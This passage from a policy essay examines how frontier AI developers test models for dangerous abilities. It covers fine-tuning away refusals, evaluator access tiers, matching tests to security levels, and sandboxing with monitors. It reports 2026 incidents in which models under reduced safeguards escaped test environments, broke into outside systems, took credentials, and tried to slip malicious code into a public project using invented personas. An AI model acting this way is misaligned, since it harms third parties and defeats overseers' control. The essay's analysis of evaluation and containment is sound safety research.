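| Dangerous ability without safeguards? | Does the protected model refuse? | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| None found | Yes | Probably safe to offer as a service or to release openly |
| None found | Not reliably | May be safe now, but the developer needs better safeguards for later models |
| Yes | Yes | May be safe as a restricted service, if the developer also guards against theft |
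| Yes | Not reliably | Not safe to offer in any form until safeguards improve |

A company that publishes only refusal results cannot show whether its model belongs in the first row or the third. The model refuses in both cases, so a customer may hardly notice the difference, but it determines whether the weights are worth stealing. In the hands of a state that has stolen its weights, a model in the third row is about as dangerous as one in the fourth.

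When Bowen and colleagues surveyed company practice in early 2025, few companies reported results both with and without safety mitigations. OpenAI did so in some detail for its o1 model. Anthropic tested what it called a "low-refusal" version for weapons risks, without specifying how often it refused, and did not report how the protected version performed. Google reported only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5, even though customers could remove the refusals from two versions of that model by fine-tuning them on data of their choice. Meta published one sentence about its weapons testing for Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek published no safety tests for its V3 model. In a separate hacking study, Meta described some models as running without guardrails, but they still refused some requests.

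If a supposedly unprotected model still refuses a fifth of the questions, as in that last case, its score will be too low, and readers may mistake the refusals for a lack of ability. Bowen and colleagues therefore want companies to use a common definition of an unprotected model, which requires it to comply whenever it can. Where the details would help an attacker, companies could send them to approved government bodies and tell the public only whether the model had crossed a threshold. The second draft of the EU Code required companies to compare a model's risk with and without mitigations.

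The survey is almost two years old and covers models that are long out of date. Its main distinction still applies, because a refusal rate is still easy to mistake for evidence about ability. Refusal rates are also an imperfect measure of safeguards. According to Kumari, Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that refusal rates and single-question tests may miss what happens when a user gradually changes the context over a long conversation.

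Reporting both results would correct the error that refusals cause, but not the one that comes from skipping fine-tuning.

### What outside testers usually get

Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy of access covers more than the model itself. Charnock and colleagues also consider what testers learn about the model and how long they have. They combine the first two into three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
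|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, which can include a helpful-only version | Minimal, such as the standing instructions the model receives and a list of its safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning on custom data | Substantial, such as how the company ran its own tests | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box, including full views of internal states | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

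The EU Code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret these terms as AL1, AL2 and AL3, respectively, though they expect the standards to change. If they are right, a company could call its access best practice without letting anyone outside fine-tune the model.

Lack of time can limit evaluators as much as lack of access. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers with three weeks or less can rarely design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat a failed run, so they mostly reuse existing methods. A week of testing may therefore miss a lot, even with all safeguards turned off.

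Outsiders recognised early on that evaluators needed deeper access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It said that the Alignment Research Center, from which METR grew, would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky abilities. Two years later, Bowen and colleagues found that independent evaluators still mostly tested models with their safeguards on, through the kind of interface customers use. Their examples include METR's tests of four OpenAI and Anthropic models and AISI's tests of four leading models.

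Open models are an exception because anyone can download the weights. When the US government's testing centre, CAISI, compared GLM-5.2 with closed American models, it did not need the developer's permission to fine-tune GLM-5.2. Outsiders can therefore study open models more deeply than closed ones.

Access to closed models has since improved most for hacking tests. In the summer of 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards and deliberately gave it internet access. On 4 August the institute reported that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions online. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which its models, also running without these safeguards, had reached real computer systems through another tester's misconfigured environment. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and later resumed them under new conditions.

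Testers with safeguard-free access now have to run the model in an isolated environment, where by default the only outside connection is to the model itself. Before a test starts, they check the isolation, partly by asking the model to try to escape and report any success. They have to state the limits of the exercise in every prompt, and software monitors the model's reasoning and actions so that a person can step in. Anthropic considers requests for internet access case by case. Safeguard-free access is much closer than an ordinary account to what someone who had stolen the weights would have. But a thief could freely connect the model to the internet, so isolated tests may miss some of what it could do with that access.

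### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside reviewers learned about a company's internal work mostly from what its staff chose to show them. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total after further visits. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers.

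Anthropic went further in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access like that of its employees. It explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The report adds that customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture are off limits, and that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

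The first results showed how much those redactions can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could tell readers which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but that is better than having to trust only the company's.

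Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. CNA describes three tiers, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Independent fine-tuning might reveal the most in biology, where refusals and suppressed knowledge can hide much of what a model can do. SecureBio can check Anthropic's reasoning and its testers' methods by reviewing the chapter, but this cannot replace a new test of the model. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access after this review.

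Anthropic's policy now requires outside review of some Risk Reports. When a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version of each section and comment publicly. The reviewers judge whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning holds. Their review could reveal that a reassuring score came from a model tested with its refusals on, but the policy does not promise them a chance to repeat the test with more access.

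OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" for evaluators in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length, and the table summarises them.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type | Saved versions of the model, training and test records, monitoring records | One run only in the first phase |
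| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems; six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff they may question |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Selected models, the tests and their results; six weeks | No publication of results on internal-only models |
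| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems, to an unspecified depth | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics objected that this was much less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. In the NPR story, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Evaluators can also ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

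The critics are right that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. But even full employee-like access would not show what a thief could do with a stolen model unless the evaluators studied that question. OpenAI chose alignment and safeguards during training and internal use as the first subjects. METR may run elicitation experiments, but only on the selected training run and only to find misbehaviour. None of the four evaluators has the task of finding out how much a state could gain by fine-tuning a stolen model for weapons work or hacking.

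Anthropic now wants deeper access to become normal across the industry. In December 2026 its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, backed giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems to assess both what models can do and how well safeguards work, Protothema reports. That would cover both halves of Bowen and colleagues' proposal and could include models the public has never seen. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, says in Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026), a news report from the same week, that the models leading companies use internally can be up to about two months more advanced than those the public knows about.

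According to Rediff, Anthropic wants companies to voluntarily accept government testing, third-party testing and embedded evaluators at first, and wants governments to require them later. Sellitto compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers to demand information, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators and negotiate what each evaluator may see.

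## Should tests assume the access that security fails to prevent?

A developer whose security would not stop a state should find out what a state could do with the stolen model. People who accept this still disagree about how to build it into testing. Matching the tests to the security is the most natural rule, but it is circular. The developer can avoid the circularity by measuring the model's ability under full access before counting its own security as protection. Most of the remaining objections are about cost, which was high in the summer of 2026.

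### Four ways to treat theft

The simplest policy is to test every model as if someone had already stolen its weights. In an online discussion of testing practice, one commenter proposed that developers publish two results, one with the company's protections in force and one where testers may fine-tune the model, change its internals or merge it with other models. For the second, the company could first train the model to resist tampering, but could not restrict what testers did to undo that training.

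This policy does not depend on anyone's judgement of the company's security. That is an advantage because a company that seems secure at the time of the test may not be a year later, when attackers have better tools. If the company later learns that its defences were weaker than it thought, it will already know what a thief could do. But the policy demands the same expensive tests from every company, whether its security could stop a state or barely stop an amateur.

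Matching the assumed access to the security achieved avoids that. METR (2024) explains that testers may have to consider fine-tuning if the developer publishes a model, someone steals it, or the developer's own employees can modify it. Fine-tuning stops being a concern when there are strong guarantees against theft, although users may still find clever prompts and tools. OpenAI's framework similarly adjusts tests to the access that attackers are expected to have. Matching also rewards good security, because a company that can keep the weights safe may skip the most expensive tests.

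A third policy is to test the product as customers will use it and leave theft to the security team. Anthropic came close to this reasoning in May 2025, when it excluded more insiders from the threats that ASL-3 covers, partly because a jailbreak was more likely than theft to give large numbers of people a model without safeguards. There is a good case for dividing the work. OpenAI lists three claims that a developer might make about malicious users: the model refuses them, monitoring catches them in time, or only trustworthy people have access. None of these claims would hold against a thief, so a better refusal test would not help. Security specialists also have their own methods, such as mock break-ins.

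However, the security team has to know how dangerous a model would be if stolen before it can decide how well to guard it. Scores from testing the finished product don't measure this. A team that has only those scores will give the least protection to the models that refuse most reliably, whatever a thief could do with them.

The last policy is to make one argument about the total risk. Anthropic does this in the Risk Reports that its current policy requires. Each report presents the evidence about a model's abilities and describes the security, deployment and alignment protections. It then assesses the risk that remains from each threat and explains whether the benefits justify the overall risk. Only this approach lets a developer treat a 2% chance of theft differently from a 20% chance. It also lets the developer accept modest security for a model that would add little to what a state can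 already do.

Such an overall argument involves so many judgements that a company can usually find a reasonable-sounding way to reach the conclusion it wants. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision. An overall argument also does not determine which tests to run. If nobody has fine-tuned the model, the company is guessing what a thief could do with it, however carefully it combines that guess with everything else.

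### The matching rule, level by level

Developers can base a testing plan on RAND's security levels, because each level defines the attackers that a developer can reasonably exclude. RAND does not link its levels to tests, so the last two columns below are inferences from its definitions.

| Security achieved | Attackers not excluded | What they would gain | Tests that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Professional hackers, crime syndicates, insiders, states | The weights, which might soon circulate widely | The same as for a model the company plans to publish |
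| SL2 | Crime syndicates, insiders, states | The weights; insiders could also alter the model in place | Fine-tuning by skilled teams, for harms that criminals or states might want to cause |
| SL3 | States | The weights, plus the specialists, computing power and secret data to improve them | Fine-tuning by specialists with large budgets, for harms that a state could newly cause |
| SL4 | States on top-priority operations | The same | The same, for abilities valuable enough to justify such an operation |
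| SL5 | Perhaps nobody | Only what customers can get | A helpful-only test, with some fine-tuning as a margin for error |

Every row should include customers, because someone may find a jailbreak however well the company guards the weights. If the company sells fine-tuning, the tests have to cover that too.

The assumed access hardly changes from SL1 to SL4, since somebody could steal the weights at each of these levels. Better security leaves fewer possible thieves and fewer harms they might cause, but the remaining thieves are the most capable, so testers have to work harder to imitate them. No leading developer has reached SL5, so for now, matching the assumed access to a developer's security requires the same access as always assuming theft. The two policies differ only in which thieves and harms testers should consider.

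### A developer at SL3

Suppose a developer fully meets SL3, which is slightly better than the ratings reported for OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026. It can stop crime syndicates and disloyal employees from stealing its model weights, but not a state that assigns 100 people to the task for a year. The tests it needs differ by field.

When the risk is that a model coaches a novice through making a known virus, a state's theft of the weights matters mainly if the state's copy leaks or the state sells it. Most people who picked up a leaked copy would have modest means, so tests that use a helpful-only version of the model and some cheap fine-tuning would cover what they could do.

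Hacking needs a more demanding test, because the state could use the model directly. Testers would remove the refusals, allow very large token budgets and many attempts, and fine-tune the model on practice break-ins. They would then compare the model with the best open-weight model, which the state already has.

To test how well a model can help design new weapons, biologists would have to fine-tune it on realistic laboratory records, or on records of similar but harmless work. This is probably the most expensive test on the list, and little published work exists to guide it. For AI research, a thorough ordinary test shows most of the capabilities a thief would get, because models do not normally refuse such work.

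If the model stays well below every threshold that matters for a state, SL3 is defensible for now. If it crosses one, the developer can improve its security, delete the model, or argue that the state would gain little from it.

A developer just below SL3 also faces possible theft by syndicates and insiders, who might sell the model to the novices it could coach. The assumed access is the same, but the risk that theft leads to help for novices changes from remote to direct. Because a security level is an assessor's judgement, a careful developer would plan its tests for one level below the one it believes it has reached.

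### Breaking the circle

The matching rule is circular. Tests show whether a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold determines the security, and the security determines what access the tests assume. The invented model from the earlier worked example scores 10 with its safeguards on and 70 for someone with the weights. The threshold is 60, and crossing it calls for security that would stop a state.

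1. The developer's security would not stop a state, so the tests assume that a state has the weights. The model scores 70 and crosses the threshold.
2. The developer improves its security until it can exclude the state.
3. The tests now assume only ordinary access. The model scores 10 and falls below the threshold.
4. A model below the threshold does not need such strong security, so the developer relaxes it and returns to the first step.

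The model has not changed. The developer has treated the success of a protection as a reason to remove it, like a government that ends a vaccination programme because the disease has become rare.

In practice, a company is more likely to start at the third step. It overrates its security, so it tests only the product, gets a low score and uses that score to justify not spending more on security. Nothing in the rule would reveal that the company had overrated its security.

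The solution is to separate two questions that the rule combines. The developer first measures what the model can do under full access, however good the security is. That result alone determines whether the model has crossed the threshold, and therefore how much security it needs. The developer then tests each protection against the access that attackers are expected to have. Testers posing as customers try to get past the refusals and filters, and mock intruders try to reach the weights. In the example, the 70 determines the security requirement, and the 10 shows that the safeguards work against customers.

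OpenAI's framework follows roughly this order. Staff first compile a Capabilities Report, which an internal advisory group uses to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. A separate Safeguards Report then assesses the protections. OpenAI notes that the two reports are similar to a pair Anthropic introduced in its policy.

Some circularity remains, however, because the framework does not require OpenAI to fine-tune a model whose weights it expects to keep private. OpenAI does require a new assessment when deployment conditions change so much that the old report no longer applies, for instance when it releases the weights. The same reasoning would apply to a company that discovers its security is worse than it had assumed, but the framework does not give that example.

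Measuring every model under full access would be expensive, so a developer could screen models first. In the worked example, having the weights added 20 points to the safeguard-free score of 50. With a margin of 25 points, the developer would run the full test only on models that scored above 35 without safeguards. It should not rely on this screening for a model it has trained to forget dangerous knowledge, because tampering usually recovered more than 30 points in experiments on such models.

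The circle is also a practical problem, because a developer may need strong security to run the tests that show whether it needs strong security. OpenAI faced this with Astra in August 2026. Eleven days after announcing the pause in work that did not meet its new security requirements, OpenAI reported that some of the model's training and evaluations met them, but a significant number of workloads were still waiting. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

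OpenAI avoided a deadlock by treating an unresolved result as if the model had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. This provisional protection wastes money if the model turns out to be below the threshold, but it lets testers work safely while they find out.

### Can testers imitate a state?

A state may have more money and expertise than any test team. Barnett and Thiergart add that a state's full capabilities are classified, so testers cannot tell how large the gap is.

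The worst-case test of gpt-oss shows how large the gap might be. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method and recommended 17 improvements. But OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. A state that had stolen a model could spend months on it and use data that no company has.

Testers can partly make up for this by measuring how fast results improve with effort. Suppose a fine-tuned model scores 40 after $10,000 of work, 46 after $100,000 and 52 after $1 million. The score of 52 alone might look safe, but if each tenfold increase in spending kept adding six points, the model would reach a threshold of 60 at about $22 million, which a state could afford. The trend could also level off, or secret data could raise the score suddenly, so the estimate needs a wide margin. Government testers may be able to narrow that margin,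 because they know more about foreign intelligence services than companies do.

The mismatch in resources matters much less when a test shows that a model is dangerous. If a modest team can get a model past the threshold, a state can too. Barnett and Thiergart similarly write that evaluations can indicate the latest point at which a developer must act. The objection is therefore a reason to distrust reassuring results from worst-case tests, but not to skip the tests.

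### Will worst-case tests trigger thresholds too early?

If a developer's tests assume a well-equipped thief, its models will reach its thresholds sooner, and the protections then required are expensive. OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If companies had to accept such expense and delays for every model because of an unlikely theft, they would be tempted to weaken the tests or redefine the thresholds.

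Most of this problem comes from having a single threshold trigger every protection at once. Suppose a model scores 50 without safeguards and 65 after fine-tuning, and the threshold is 60. The danger is real when someone can fine-tune the model, so the warning is not premature. But customers who cannot fine-tune it will not get it to the threshold. The developer should guard the weights better, but it can leave its customer filters as they are unless it sells fine-tuning.

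The response can also be weaker where open models already offer the same ability, since theft then adds little risk. OpenAI allows itself to reduce its safeguards if a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

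### Does wider access make theft more likely?

Every additional person who can work with a model is someone a spy could recruit or whose account an intruder could take over. Charnock and colleagues describe several risks from outside testers. A malicious tester could use a helpful-only model for a real cyberattack. Testers who see detailed probabilities for a model's outputs may be able to work out parts of its design. People who evaluate several companies' models may unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to another.

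Some of the developer's own staff already have access to the weights, so they could do much of the work that the matching rule requires. But adding internal testers would increase the number of people with access, and Anthropic made reducing that number a priority in 2026. A small permanent team would add less risk than a new group of testers for every model.

Besides controlled interfaces that keep the weights on the company's servers, Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, and supervised rooms at the company for the most sensitive material. Other industries already use these measures, but they take staff time, and some developers have few people with the right experience. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that the cost of training gives owners a strong incentive to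 control who can reach the raw weights. A company may therefore cite security when it would rather not share. Offering outsiders fine-tuning through a controlled interface would be a fair test of whether security is the real obstacle.

### What tests without safeguards cost in 2026

A model that testers have trained to be as dangerous as possible is itself a hazard, because anyone who stole it could skip that training. The incidents of summer 2026 suggest that even less extreme versions are hard to control. The models in those incidents were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their hacking ability, and they reached real computer systems. None of the companies' accounts describes a model trained for maximum danger.

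OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious case, the July break-in at Hugging Face. The models had first escaped from an isolated test environment. They also got into parts of OpenAI's research systems, and at one point had administrator access to a research cluster. They were trying to pass a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the models discussed in messages to one another. The test thus damaged the security that the matching rule takes as its starting point.

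In the British case, the models had internet access by design. They took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and an OpenAI model took two. In the worst case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

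Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic had run 141,006 hacking evaluations when it disclosed its three incidents. The rate was about one incident per 47,000 evaluations, but the models still took credentials from two organisations. The earliest breach was in April, and Anthropic found the breaches only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure led it to check its own tests. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said many security professionals would see this as "sloppy".

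The matching rule would lead to more tests of this kind if it were widely applied, so these problems are drawbacks of the rule as well as results of particular mistakes. There were also delays, including Anthropic's pause in outside hacking tests. OpenAI (2026) began to review how it handles testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

Much of the danger was avoidable, however, because testers can remove the protections that hide a model's ability and keep those that contain it. Refusals and blocking filters distort a test of hacking ability. Software that reads the model's reasoning and alerts a person does not affect the result unless someone stops the run. OpenAI had such monitors but did not use them on these tests. It later found that the current version of its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic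 admitted that its large security effort in the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

Some protections do force a choice between safety and realism. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public product could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. But someone who stole the model weights would not use that product, so a test that kept those protections in place might miss what the thief could do. Internet access involves a similar trade-off. AISI now requires testers to justify it each time, and is building finer network controls and live monitoring that it hopes will keep the tests realistic.

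Impossible tasks are easier to eliminate. Models that could not solve a task in the intended way tended to look for other routes, and in some of AISI's runs a faulty prompt led the model to believe that no permitted solution existed. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm, before they start, that every task can be solved.

A developer that fine-tunes a version of its model to be dangerous could use harmless stand-in tasks where possible, keep that version's weights on isolated machines under stronger protection than the original model, and delete them after the test. Deleting the weights prevents later theft, but it also prevents an outside reviewer from repeating the test. For a model near a threshold, it may be worth keeping the dangerous version until a reviewer has examined it.

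### Applying the rule when security ratings are secret

Outsiders can check whether a company has matched its tests to its security only if they know how good that security is, and they usually do not know. Even the SL3 ratings of December 2026 became public only through unnamed sources.

But outsiders can apply the rule without those details. Anthropic has said that no leading developer can stop the most capable states from stealing model weights, so outsiders can assume that such a state could get them and can ask to see tests that reflect this. If a company thinks it deserves a more favourable assumption, the burden is on the company to present its evidence, because it has the information.

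A company can also name the attackers it expects to stop without explaining how an attack might succeed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called on OpenAI to state which threats and actors it planned to withstand and which it did not. The paper also called for outside security audits, or at least reports that competent testers had tried a particular attack and failed.

Anthropic's rules on redaction offer another partial answer. Anthropic must disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report, and its outside reviewers comment on whether the missing material affects any of their disagreements with the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the company's board, can request such a review and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers need experience with tests of dangerous abilities and with the ways such tests can mislead. The policy does not specifically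 require expertise in protecting weights, though Anthropic may give different sections to different specialists. A security specialist could tell outsiders which tests to expect by publishing a single sentence confirming that the company could probably stop crime syndicates but not states.
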